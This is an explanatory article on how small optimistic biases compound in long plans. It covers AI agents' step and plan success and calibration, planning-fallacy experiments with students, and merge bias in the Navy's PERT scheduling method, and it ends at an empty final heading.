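# How Small Optimistic Biases Compound in Long Plans, from Megaprojects to AI Agents

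## When errors in single steps compound and when they do not

Optimistic bias is a systematic tendency to overestimate the chance of success or underestimate cost and time. Psychologists have studied it in people's predictions of when they will finish a task, and project researchers in the budgets of large public works. The same problem now arises with AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task on its own, choosing actions and reading their results.

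A long plan has many parts, and the forecast for the whole usually rests on forecasts for those parts, each of which may be only slightly too optimistic. Whether those small errors grow, keep their size or disappear in the total depends on how the parts combine. Much of this effect can be calculated, usually with simple arithmetic.

### Steps, plans and two kinds of confidence

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates long tasks with an agent that books a flight. The agent gets a list of search results and checks each flight's times, baggage allowance and airline reviews. It then applies any discounts, picks a flight by cost and travel time, and books it. Each of these actions is a step, the whole sequence is the plan, and one complete attempt is a run.

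Such an agent's step-level confidence is how sure it is that it has done a single step correctly, such as reading the baggage allowance. Its plan-level confidence is how likely it thinks the user is to end up with the right ticket, given everything known so far. The agent might judge the whole task directly, or it might combine its forecasts for the steps into a chained estimate.

### The product rule

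Suppose the booking takes 20 steps, any single error ruins it, and each step succeeds with probability 0.95 whatever happened before. The chance that all the steps succeed is then the product of the single chances:

$$P(\text{plan succeeds}) = p^{n} = 0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

If the agent is slightly too optimistic and estimates 0.98 for each step, its estimate for all 20 steps is 0.98 to the power 20, or 0.67. An error of three percentage points per step nearly doubles the plan's forecast.

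| Steps | True plan success (0.95 per step) | Stated plan success (0.98 per step) | Stated divided by true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 4.7 |

The ratio in the last column keeps growing as the number of steps increases. The gap in percentage points is widest near 30 steps, at about 33 points, and then shrinks because both figures approach zero.

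Sinha and colleagues also use the formula to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of success drops below a chosen rate s. The limit is ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the success rate per step. If an agent's true step success rate is 0.95, its chance of success falls below one half at step 14. If it believes the rate is 0.98, it expects this to happen at step 35. Once step accuracy is already high, a small real gain lets an agent complete much longer tasks.

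This calculation assumes that step accuracy is constant and independent of earlier steps, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues state both assumptions and adopt them only for illustration. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, starts from a similar assumption, that a task succeeds only if all its subtasks do. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call the product of the step accuracies "only a baseline".

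### Sums and factors

Costs mostly add, and a bias in a sum does not compound. If a planner budgets 90 for each of ten items that will actually cost 100, the total budget is 900 instead of 1,000, which is 10% too low, the same as for each item. With a hundred such items, the total would still be 10% too low. Independent random errors partly cancel, so ten errors of about 10% each leave an error of only about 3% in the total, but a bias does not cancel because it shifts every estimate in the same direction. Durations also add when tasks follow one another, but when branches run in parallel, the slowest one sets the finishing date.

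However, a single budget line is often the product of several estimates. A planner expects to hire ten cranes at 1,000 a day for 100 days, for a total of one million. If quantity, price and duration each come out 10% higher, the bill is for eleven cranes at 1,100 a day for 110 days, or 1,331,000, which is 33% over. If all ten lines of the budget are products with the same errors, the total is also 33% over, because adding the lines does not change the percentage.

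### Steps that share a cause

The product rule assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently, but steps in one task share the same website, the same misreading of the request, and the same gaps in what the model knows. Suppose that half of all booking tasks involve a well-built site, where the agent never errs, and half a badly built one, where each step succeeds 90% of the time. Averaged over tasks, a step still succeeds 95% of the time. But a 20-step plan succeeds in all the easy tasks and 12% of the hard ones, or 56% overall, compared with the 36% that the product rule predicts. The success rate is higher because the errors are concentrated in the hard tasks, where many of them occur in runs that have already failed.

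Huseby and Dahl prove a general version of this result from reliability theory in *STK3405*, a lecture course at the University of Oslo. It applies to components that are "associated", which roughly means that learning some of them work never makes the others less likely to work. The chance that all such components work is at least the product of their individual chances. For backups, where only one component needs to work, the chance of success is at most what it would be if the components were independent. Suppose the agent gets two tries at a step and needs only one to work. If the tries are independent and each has a 0.95 chance of success, both fail once in 400 cases. On the mixed websites above, both fail once in 200, because the second try meets the same bad site as the first.

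Repeated runs of the same tasks suggest that agents' tasks differ in this way. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task agents can complete, has run the same tasks many times. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of these runs by Nguyen and Fithian, which found that the runs in a set either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of sets, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. The outcome therefore depends largely on features of the task beyond its length, which METR uses to sort tasks. This fits the half-easy, half-hard example well, though we cannot tell from counts of whole runs which steps went wrong together.

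Dependence between errors can also lower a plan's chance of success. If each step of a 20-step plan succeeds 95% of the time, the plan's chance of success can be anywhere from 0% to 95%. It is 95% if all the errors fall in the same 5% of runs. It is 0% if no two errors ever fall in the same run, because the twenty separate shares of 5% then cover every run. Neither extreme is realistic, but a forecaster who knows only the average step success still knows little about the plan's chance of success.

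The chain rule of probability removes the difficulty, at a price:

$$P(A_1 \text{ and } A_2 \text{ and} \dots \text{and } A_n) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1) \cdots P(A_n \mid A_1,\dots,A_{n-1})$$

Each A stands for the success of one step, and the bar means "given that". The rule holds whether or not the steps are independent, as long as each probability assumes that all earlier steps succeeded. In the website example, the first step succeeds 95% of the time. After nineteen successes, the twentieth succeeds 98.8% of the time, because an agent that has got this far is probably on the good site. Multiplying the twenty conditional probabilities gives 56%, the correct chance that all twenty steps succeed. But someone has to supply those probabilities, and for late steps that means judging a situation that has not yet arisen.

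### What repair does

The product rule also assumes that an error cannot be repaired. If the agent catches and fixes 80% of its errors before they do harm, the effective failure rate per step drops from 5% to 1%, and the chance of completing 20 steps successfully rises from 36% to 82% (0.99^20). This helps the user more than any plausible improvement in the agent's forecasts would.

Wang and colleagues analyze a somewhat more realistic model, in which an error puts a run into a contaminated state, from which it can either recover or fail irreversibly. Using illustrative rather than measured probabilities, they set the chance of a new error at 3% per step and the chance that a contaminated run fails irreversibly at 5% per step. With no recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps, and about half of those are contaminated. With a 25% chance of recovery per step, about 60% survive.

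Older evidence on unaided self-correction suggests a repair rate far below the 80% guess. *The Horizon Gap*, a 2026 survey, reports a comparison of three models on reasoning problems in which GPT-3.5 fixed 26.8% of its own errors without outside help and the strongest model fixed 16.7%. At those rates, the 20-step plan would succeed 47% and 43% of the time, not far above the 36% without any repair. These figures are better read as a warning about unaided correction than as an estimate for today's agents, because current models are far stronger and agents get error messages and test results that a model working alone does not.

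Feedback helps only if the agent acts on it. Wang and colleagues had a language model, Claude, annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, some message or observation contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents did not use it in 88% of those cases. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, and none of the responses fixed the error. The sample includes only failed runs, and any run that an agent rescued would have counted as a success, so the study shows how repair fails but cannot measure how often it works.

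At the other extreme, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits a task into the smallest possible pieces and corrects errors in each piece. The system finished the task, although by the product rule even a 50% chance of finishing a million steps requires fewer than one uncorrected error per million. The method requires a task that splits into tiny pieces that can be checked, and much ordinary work, such as booking a suitable flight, does not split so cleanly.

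### The multiple-stage fallacy

In the website example, simply multiplying the probabilities gave too low an estimate. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considers this a common mistake and calls it the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many stages that an outcome requires, gives each a probability, multiplies them, and concludes that the outcome is very unlikely.

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four. By Silver's estimates, the remaining two should have left him a 25% chance, but his chance on prediction markets was 74%.

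Yudkowsky names three causes. First, people multiply probabilities that do not assume success at the earlier stages. Even forecasters who know the chain rule tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs less than experiencing it. Someone in 2015 who imagined Trump winning four stages would still have pictured a weak candidate. Second, people overlook other routes to the outcome, so a stage they list may not be necessary. Third, they avoid extreme probabilities. If every stage gets between 50% and 90%, a forecaster can make any outcome look improbable by listing enough stages, and one who already doubts the outcome has a reason to list more.

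The essay also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, that no alternative route seemed nearly as likely as the main one, and that Yudkowsky should show more cases before calling the method a fallacy. A separate post, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), returned to the argument. Silver conceded part of the point. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a MetaFilter discussion thread, quotes his judgment that 2% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. Six equally likely stages give an overall chance of 10% to 15% if each has a chance of roughly 68% to 73%. So an error of about 20 percentage points at each stage was enough to make the final forecast five to seven times too low.

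Kaufman is right about the method, because the chain rule is a theorem, and a forecaster who uses it with good conditional probabilities and lists only stages that are really necessary commits no fallacy. Yudkowsky is right about the inputs people tend to use. Multiplication enlarges whatever bias the step estimates contain, in either direction. An agent whose steps succeed 99% of the time, but which cautiously states 95%, will give a 20-step plan a 36% chance of success when the real chance is 82%. Alternative routes matter for agents too, since an agent that finds one booking site down can often try another. We therefore have to measure whether a given agent's chained estimates run high or low.

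### How to score a forecast

A single run cannot show that a 70% forecast was wrong, so researchers check two separate properties over many runs. The first is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When an agent gives runs an 80% chance of success, about 80% of them should succeed. The second is discrimination, which means that the agent is more confident in runs that succeed than in runs that fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies three common measures of these properties to agents.

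- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts the forecasts into groups of similar confidence. In each group it takes the gap between average confidence and the actual success rate, and then it averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Zero is best.
- **The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. It reflects calibration and discrimination together, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating an honest belief.
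- **AUROC** measures discrimination alone. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one success and one failure at random, and bet that the success had the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) credits the Brier score to a 1950 paper, AUROC to Hanley and McNeil (1982), and ECE to Guo and colleagues (2017).

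Three forecasters each estimate the probability of success for ten runs of the booking agent, of which six succeed and four fail. The first gives every run 0.6. The second gives 0.8 to five runs, four of which succeed, and 0.4 to the other five, two of which succeed. The third gives 0.95 to every run that succeeds and 0.85 to every run that fails.

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
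| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 or 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 or 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated and cannot tell a success from a failure. All it knows is the base rate, the share of attempts that succeed. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) makes the same complaint about ECE: a forecaster who always states the base rate scores a perfect 0 and is no help in deciding which outputs to trust. (Its AUROC of 0.5 depends on counting ties as half a win, as *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) does. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print counts strict wins only and would give it 0.)

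The third forecaster ranks the runs perfectly, but it gives an 85% chance of success to runs that all fail, and its Brier score is the worst of the three. No rescaling can make the first forecaster informative, but anyone with a record of past runs can easily correct the third by mapping 0.95 to a higher number and 0.85 to a much lower one. This doesn't change its AUROC, which stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order.

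The hopeful agent from the product rule does worse than any of them. It gives a 98% chance of success to steps that succeed 95% of the time, so its ECE on steps is 0.03, which looks excellent. On 20-step plans it forecasts 67% success where 36% succeed, and its ECE is 0.31. Good calibration on steps doesn't guarantee good calibration on plans, so a developer who wants to know how well an agent is calibrated on plans has to score its forecasts for whole plans.

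Rabanser and colleagues did this for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, asking each agent for its confidence after it had finished a task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, but not on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and working with files, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even a high AUROC can mislead if the runs come from tasks of mixed difficulty, because a forecaster can get one just by recognising hard tasks. Wang and colleagues point to pooled data on failure prediction in which almost every pair of runs used to calculate the reported AUROC came from different tasks. Predictions made early in a run were close to chance when compared within a single task.

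## Students' deadlines and compound bets: the planning fallacy in experiments

The product rule gives the right forecast for a plan whose steps are independent, but planners seldom multiply the probabilities of the steps. They estimate a figure or a date from their overall impression of the plan. Psychologists have tested such estimates with bets on marbles, whose odds can be calculated, and with students' deadlines, for which the researchers had to wait to see when the students finished.

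### Bets on seven marbles

In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) let people choose between a bet on one event and a bet on a series of such events. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the bets as draws from bags of red and white marbles, with each marble returned before the next draw.

| Bet | How to win | True chance |
|---|---|---|
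| Simple | Draw red once from a bag that is 50% red | 0.50 |
| Conjunctive | Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 0.9^7 ≈ 0.48 |
| Disjunctive | Draw red at least once in seven draws from a bag that is 10% red | 1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 0.52 |

A significant majority preferred betting on seven reds in a row to the simple bet, and the simple bet to betting on at least one red in seven draws, so both times they chose the less likely event.

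Tversky and Kahneman explain both choices by anchoring, the habit of starting from a number at hand and adjusting it too little. The 90% chance of a single red draw keeps the estimate for seven red draws in a row too high, and the 10% chance keeps the estimate for "at least one" too low. They report the same habit in arithmetic. High school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8, which is 40,320. Their median answer was 2,250 when the problem on the blackboard began with 8, and 512 when it began with 1.

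Tversky and Kahneman then apply this to planning. Like the bet on seven red draws, a new product succeeds only if every event in a series occurs, so a planner who starts from the high chance of each event will overestimate the chance that they all occur.

People in these bets knew the contents of the bag, and so the odds of each step, so all their optimism came from how they combined the steps. The hopeful agent in the earlier example multiplied correctly but started from step estimates that were too high, and a real planner can make both mistakes.

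We can't tell from the bets how large the combining error is, because someone who put the chance of succeeding on all seven draws at 51% would choose the same gamble as someone who put it at 80%. The draws are also independent by design. When steps share a cause, as on the good and bad booking sites, the true chance of completing them all can be well above the product of their separate chances, so an intuitive estimate above that product may be more accurate. The results don't contradict Yudkowsky, because he was criticizing people who write down a list of stages and multiply, while Bar-Hillel's subjects were judging the series as a whole.

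### The inside and the outside view

Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*, a technical report for the US Defense Department that became a journal article in 1979. They observe that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take despite long experience of missed schedules. Wishful thinking explains some of this, but people also often make this error when they are penalized for estimates that are too low.

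Kahneman and Tversky base their explanation on two kinds of information. Singular information is about the current case, such as the author, style and plot of a new novel. Distributional information is about how similar cases turned out, such as the usual sales of novels. They call planning only from the parts of the present project an internal approach, and treating the project as one of many an external approach. Later writers call these the inside view and the outside view.

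The inside view tends to produce underestimates for the reason the marble bets suggest. A building is finished on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes, unusual weather and so on. If there are ten independent disturbances, each with a seemingly negligible 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 40%. Planners often add a margin for slippage, but Kahneman and Tversky think this is rarely enough, because the new estimate stays too close to the old one. A planner who takes the outside view asks instead how long such projects usually last, and that figure includes delays that nobody could have named in advance.

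Taking the outside view still requires judgment about which projects count as similar. To forecast a book's sales, the class could be books by the same author, books on the same topic, or all hardcover novels. A broad class gives better statistics but includes books that have little in common with this one. Kahneman and Tversky also suggest asking experts by what percentage a new product will exceed its budget, because this is more likely to make them think of past overruns. If asked what the product will cost, they will probably break the cost into components. Kahneman and Tversky say that nobody had yet evaluated their procedures systematically. Planners later developed the outside view into reference class forecasting, which uses a statistical record of comparable projects.

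### Thesis students and their worst cases

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested the account on students in five studies. In the first, they telephoned 37 psychology students in the last semester of an honors thesis and asked each for three forecasts: a best estimate of when they would submit, a date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and a date if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when each student submitted.

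| Forecast | Predicted days (mean) | Actual days (mean) | Finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |

Fewer than half of the students met even their worst-case date. The averages leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later, so the real average delay was longer. But the average best estimate was 21.6 days too early mainly because some theses were very late. Many students missed by no more than five or ten days, and almost nobody finished much early.

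The forecasts were still informative, since students who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. The worst-case forecasts were much less biased than the best estimates but no more accurate. Ignoring direction, they missed by 23.2 days on average, compared with 22.6 for the best estimates. Some students became far too pessimistic when asked for a worst case, and their errors offset those of students who were still too optimistic.

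In the second study, 104 students each named a school task and another task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they intended to finish within a week. They predicted when they would finish each task and stated how certain they were of finishing by then. They were 74% certain about the school tasks but finished only 37% of them on time. For the other tasks, they were 70% certain and finished 43% on time. In a third study, on school projects, students were 84% certain and finished 44% on time. Certainty was only weakly related to finishing on time in the second study and not significantly related in the third. Buehler and colleagues had told some students in the second study that they would check the predictions against the outcome, and those students were just as optimistic. That counts against the idea that people predict early dates just to make a good impression. However, the students reported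 their own finishing times in both studies.

### What people think about when they predict

The third study also examined how the students arrived at their dates. 78 students said their thoughts aloud into a tape recorder while predicting when they would finish a school project, and 67 of the recordings were usable. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were plans for the project or pictures of it going well, and 3% were about things that might go wrong. Past experiences, mostly successes, made up 7%. Only about 1% of the thoughts were about past failures, such as one student's remark that "I never have completed something when I really wanted to."

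This fits the inside view closely, but what people say aloud is an incomplete record of what influences them. The students seldom mentioned their deadlines either, yet their predictions followed the deadlines very closely. Students who finished on time did not mention the past significantly more often than those who were late, but there were so few mentions that the study could hardly have detected a benefit from doing so.

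Buehler and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 123 students were given a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. The computer recorded when each student finished. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first described how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group did this too, then worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern, and wrote a plausible story of how that could happen.

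| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | On time | Average miss, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Recalled it and connected it to the task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 days |

Recall alone made no significant difference. Students wrote down that they usually finish about a day before the deadline and then predicted that this time they would finish days earlier. Connecting the past to the present task removed the bias but did not reduce the average error. As with the worst-case thesis dates, the correction shifted the forecasts as a group without making it easier to tell which students would be late. It is also unclear which part of the exercise worked. Writing any story in which the task takes longer might have had the same effect, and no group did only that.

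The experiment also shows a risk in the outside view. Read the Sequences, a website that collects Yudkowsky's essays, recommends asking how long similar projects took and ignoring everything special about this one: "This answer is true. Deal with it." If the students had based their predictions for the tutorial on their usual habit of finishing about a day before the deadline, those predictions would have been about two and a half days too late on average, a larger bias than the 1.3 days of optimism in the group with no instruction. The tutorial, an hour of compulsory work on a computer, was evidently not much like their other assignments.

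In the last study, new students predicted when members of the uninstructed group would finish. These observers predicted 8.5 days on average, while the students doing the work predicted 5.5 and took 6.8, so the observers were more cautious but no more accurate. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the other student's past record, compared with 2% of the students doing the work. But observers who saw only the student's plans, with no record, still predicted 8.0 days. Much of their caution seems to have come from judging somebody else's plan instead of making their own.

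### Splitting a task into parts

Several experiments have found that thinking about a task in more detail makes time estimates less biased, the reverse of what we would expect if thinking about details caused the error. Kruger and Evans reported in 2004 that people gave less biased estimates after first thinking through all the parts of a task, which psychologists call unpacking. The tasks included preparing food and getting ready for a date, according to *Improving Time Estimation in Witness Memory*, which considers the same technique for eyewitnesses who must judge how long a crime lasted. Moher (2012), in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, connects the result with support theory, a theory of probability judgment in which spelling out the parts of an event gives them more weight. On this account, people underestimate how long a task will take because they overlook some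 of its steps.

Forsyth and Burt reported a related result in 2008, which they called the segmentation effect. In all three of their experiments, the times people set aside for a task's subtasks added up to significantly more than the time set aside for the whole task. People might have been rounding each small estimate up to a convenient figure, so in the third experiment they answered by marking a point on a time line. The effect remained, which suggests that rounding is probably not the cause.

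The effect of more steps on optimism therefore depends on whether the plan itself is longer or is only described in more detail. Under the product rule, if every step has the same small bias, a longer plan's forecast has a larger proportional error. In the unpacking experiments, the job stays the same and only the description becomes more detailed. Durations add, and no step takes less than zero time, so each step a planner remembers can only raise the total. More detail also lowers a multiplied probability, as Silver's six stages did for Trump. For a given plan, a longer list makes either forecast less hopeful, but whether it also makes it more accurate depends on what was wrong with the original forecast.

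Suppose a job has ten steps that each take an hour. A planner who thinks of only seven steps, and estimates those correctly, will forecast seven hours, which is 30% too low. Listing every step fixes this error. But if the planner lists all ten and allows 54 minutes for each, the total is still 10% too low, and splitting the steps further will not help if the pieces are underestimated by the same proportion.

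The evidence that unpacking tasks reduces the planning fallacy is mixed. *Backward planning*, a paper Buehler co-wrote on planning from the goal back to the present, lists Kruger and Evans, and Forsyth and Burt, as evidence for splitting tasks, and experiments by Byram and by Connolly and Dean as evidence against it. Huang (2021) randomly assigned workers on Amazon's online job market to one of two surveys, one of which asked them to unpack a to-do list. The workers given that survey did unpack the list, but the planning fallacy did not shrink measurably. Carney (2023) reported on a conference poster that unpacking lengthened estimates only when the uncertainty was aleatory, meaning it came from chance rather than a lack of knowledge. Carney had not yet tested whether the longer estimates were closer to actual completion times.

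Moher's thesis examined whether the unpacking effect depends on how far in the future the task lies. It drew on construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events more abstractly. That theory now looks weak. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference report, reports that 19 of 20 published studies of the theory failed to replicate when repeated with much larger samples, 6,513 people in all. The audit sampled studies of the theory in general, so it doesn't change the evidence for the unpacking effect itself, but it removes much of the reason to expect distance in time to explain when unpacking works.

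### Neglected or misremembered

*Knowledge of Previous Tasks* (2018) points out that the inside-view account assumes people know how long similar tasks took but fail to use that knowledge. Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed in 2005 that people instead remember past tasks as shorter than they were. A forecast that follows those memories faithfully will be too short even without any optimism about the future.

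*Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* (2014) summarizes the case for this view. Influences that distort people's memory of how long a task took distort their predictions in the same way. Correcting the memory is also one of the few interventions that have made predictions both more accurate and less biased. None of the manipulations by Buehler and colleagues did both. If the memory account is right, people need a record of how long the work took, because asking them to reflect on the past will not help much.

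Griffin and Buehler published a reply. The 1994 studies already contained findings that the memory account does not easily explain. In a classroom survey, students said they had finished about two thirds of their past projects later than expected, so they had not forgotten being late. In the tutorial experiment, if students had based their predictions directly on their memories, they would have predicted finishing later than they actually finished.

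The two sides may partly be describing different forecasts. *Self-regulation of time* (2022) distinguishes predictions of working time from predictions of the finishing date. A student may correctly remember handing in essays the day before they were due and still wrongly believe that an essay takes six hours to write. Misremembered durations would distort the estimate of hours. The finishing date also depends on obstacles along the way, which Buehler's students seldom mentioned when making their predictions.

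### When people overestimate

Researchers disagree even about the direction of the bias in estimates of working time. *Self-regulation of time* notes that some researchers find mostly underestimates, while others point out that the results go both ways. *The effect that rounding to prototypical values has on expected duration estimation* (Forsyth and Burt, 2006) cites an earlier study in which people overestimated how long seven of ten everyday tasks would take.

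The length of a task seems to affect people's estimates. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment by Halkjelsvik and colleagues at the University of Oslo. Students imagined having already read part of a book, so they had no reason to set an ambitious target. Some estimated how long it had taken to read 2 pages or 32 pages, and their answers implied a faster reading speed for the longer text. Others estimated how many pages they had read in 3 minutes or 48 minutes, and their answers implied a slower speed for the longer period.

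Both results make sense if people increase their estimates too little as the quantity grows. General optimism about one's own speed cannot explain both. The longer text was 16 times the length of the shorter one, but people allowed less than 16 times as much time for it. The longer period was also 16 times the shorter one, and people expected to read less than 16 times as many pages in it. Someone who estimates this way can easily allow too much time for short tasks and too little for long ones.

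This would also produce a segmentation effect. Suppose a person allows 12 minutes for a 10-minute task, and 90 minutes for a 100-minute job made up of ten such tasks. The ten separate estimates add up to 120 minutes. Splitting the job turns a forecast that was 10% too low into one that is 20% too high, even though the person forgot no steps the first time.

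## The Polaris missile schedule: how fair step estimates give an optimistic plan

Buehler's students finished late because their forecasts were too hopeful, but a schedule can be too optimistic even when every estimate in it is fair. PERT (Program Evaluation and Review Technique) is a scheduling method with this flaw. The US Navy devised it in 1958 for Polaris, its programme to build a ballistic missile that a submerged submarine could launch.

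The Navy's Special Projects Office, which managed Polaris, had been tracking progress with milestones and bar charts. These charts didn't show which steps depended on which, so a subsystem could seem to be going well even when a minor delay in it was about to hold up something important elsewhere. The office's *Program Evaluation Research Task, Summary Report, Phase 1* (1958) estimated that a full schedule might have to include more than 5,000 events, and proposed using a computer to track them.

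### From three estimates to a date

A planner using PERT first draws the project as a network. Each arrow is a step, such as a series of motor tests. Each circle is an event, which occurs only when every step leading to it is finished. The steps that follow it can then begin.

Engineers then give three estimates for each step. The optimistic time, a, is one they have practically no hope of beating. The most likely time is m. The pessimistic time, b, is one that perhaps one in a hundred similar steps would need, leaving aside wrecks, unusual strikes and other "acts of God". Two formulas turn these into an average and a variance:

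$$t_e = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6} \qquad\qquad \sigma^2 = \left(\frac{b-a}{6}\right)^2$$

For a step with estimates of 6, 9 and 18 weeks, the expected time is 10 weeks and the standard deviation is 2 weeks. The expected time is longer than the most likely time, 9 weeks, because the estimates allow for the step finishing 9 weeks late but only 3 weeks early.

PERT's designers chose the first formula to avoid optimistic bias. They thought a step would take longer than its most likely time more often than it would take less, so they set the average a third of the way from that time to the midpoint of the range. They had no data on real durations and picked the underlying curve, a beta distribution, by intuition. They also wanted estimates from the engineers doing the work, because the dates in plans and contracts had been set in haste and under other pressures. Asking about small steps helped because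 official schedules seldom listed them, so an engineer had no published date to repeat.

The computer adds the expected times along each path through the network. Where several paths meet, it keeps the longest expected time and ignores the others. In the Navy's worked example, one event must wait for two branches, which are expected to finish in weeks 58 and 85, so PERT puts the event in week 85. The longest path to the final event is the critical path. A week's delay on this path delays the whole project by a week, while steps elsewhere usually have some slack.

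Finally, PERT adds the variances along the critical path and treats the finishing date as normally distributed, which gives a probability of meeting any deadline. The example project has an expected finish in week 92, with a standard deviation of about 6 weeks. Its existing schedule had it finishing in week 82, and under PERT the chance of meeting that date is 5%.

### Waiting for the last branch

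Ignoring the shorter branch does no harm when the branches are 27 weeks apart, because the shorter one will almost never finish last, but it does matter when they are close. Suppose two branches each independently take either 8 or 12 weeks, with equal chances, so each averages 10. The next stage can start in week 8 only if both take 8 weeks, which happens a quarter of the time. If either takes 12, the next stage has to wait until week 12, even if the other finished early. The average start is therefore week 11, but PERT puts it in week 10.

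This is called merge bias, and it follows from a general inequality:

$$E[\max(X_1,\dots,X_n)] \ge \max(E[X_1],\dots,E[X_n])$$

Each X is the time one branch takes, and E means the average. The last branch to finish takes at least as long as every other branch, so the average time for the last finish is at least as long as any single branch's average. The two sides are equal only if the same branch always finishes last. The project isn't done until every branch is, so its average duration is the left-hand side, but PERT calculates the right-hand side.

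For two independent, normally distributed branches with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected finish is μ + σ/√π, or about μ + 0.56σ. If each averages 10 weeks with a standard deviation of 2, like the step above, that is 11.1 weeks. More branches make it later:

| Branches | Expected finish (weeks) | Chance that all finish by week 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 25% |
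| 5 | 12.3 | 3% |
| 10 | 13.1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 15.0 | practically 0 |

In every row, PERT gives an expected finish of 10 weeks and a 50% chance of meeting that date. Going from ten branches to a hundred adds only two weeks to the actual expected finish, but the chance of meeting the date falls much faster because it is the product of the branches' individual chances. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's scheduling guidance, uses the example of two paths that each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. If they are independent, the chance that both finish on time is 36%.

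The effect also depends on how close the branches are in average length. In *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem*, Van Slyke (1963) simulated two branches, each with a standard deviation of about 1. One branch averaged 10. When the other averaged 8, the expected finish was 10.04. It rose to 10.35 when the other averaged 9.5, and to 10.56 when both averaged 10.

When a project has several merge points in a row, their biases add. Five successive stages that each wait for two of the 10-week branches take 55.6 weeks on average, compared with PERT's 50. PERT's figure is about 10% too low, the same as for one stage. So merge bias does not compound with the length of a plan in the way that errors in step success do, although it grows with the number of branches at each merge. (The same arithmetic explains why the best-looking of several uncertain projects tends to disappoint.)

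PERT's designers knew about the bias. In an appendix to their 1958 report, they wrote that the calculated times are "too small" and gave the example of two parallel steps that each take a year on average, with a standard deviation of one month. Finishing both takes about twelve and a half months on average. They guessed that the bias in their results might come to a couple of months. An exact calculation had to allow for paths that share steps, which seemed too much for the medium-speed computer they wanted to use. They also liked the simplicity of a single critical path.

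### Branches that share their delays

The table assumes independent branches, but real branches often wait for the same supplier or test site. A delay that hits all branches equally doesn't put any of them behind the others, so it adds nothing to merge bias. For two branches with correlation ρ, the expected delay beyond μ is σ√((1−ρ)/π). At a correlation of 0.5, our two branches finish after 10.8 weeks on average instead of 11.1. Ten branches, each pair with that correlation, finish after 12.2 weeks on average instead of 13.1. At a correlation of 0.9, the averages are 10.4 weeks for two branches and 11.0 for ten. The bias disappears if the branches always take the same time as each other.

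Van Slyke simulated two paths of five steps each, where each step averaged 10 with a standard deviation of 1. PERT gives an average finishing time of 50 for this network. The simulated average was 51.24 when the paths had no steps in common. Sharing three steps lowered it to 50.80 but raised the variance from 3.8 to 4.6. When branches share delays, a planner will get the average nearly right, but the finishing date will be harder to predict.

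### How large the error is, and how simulation removes it

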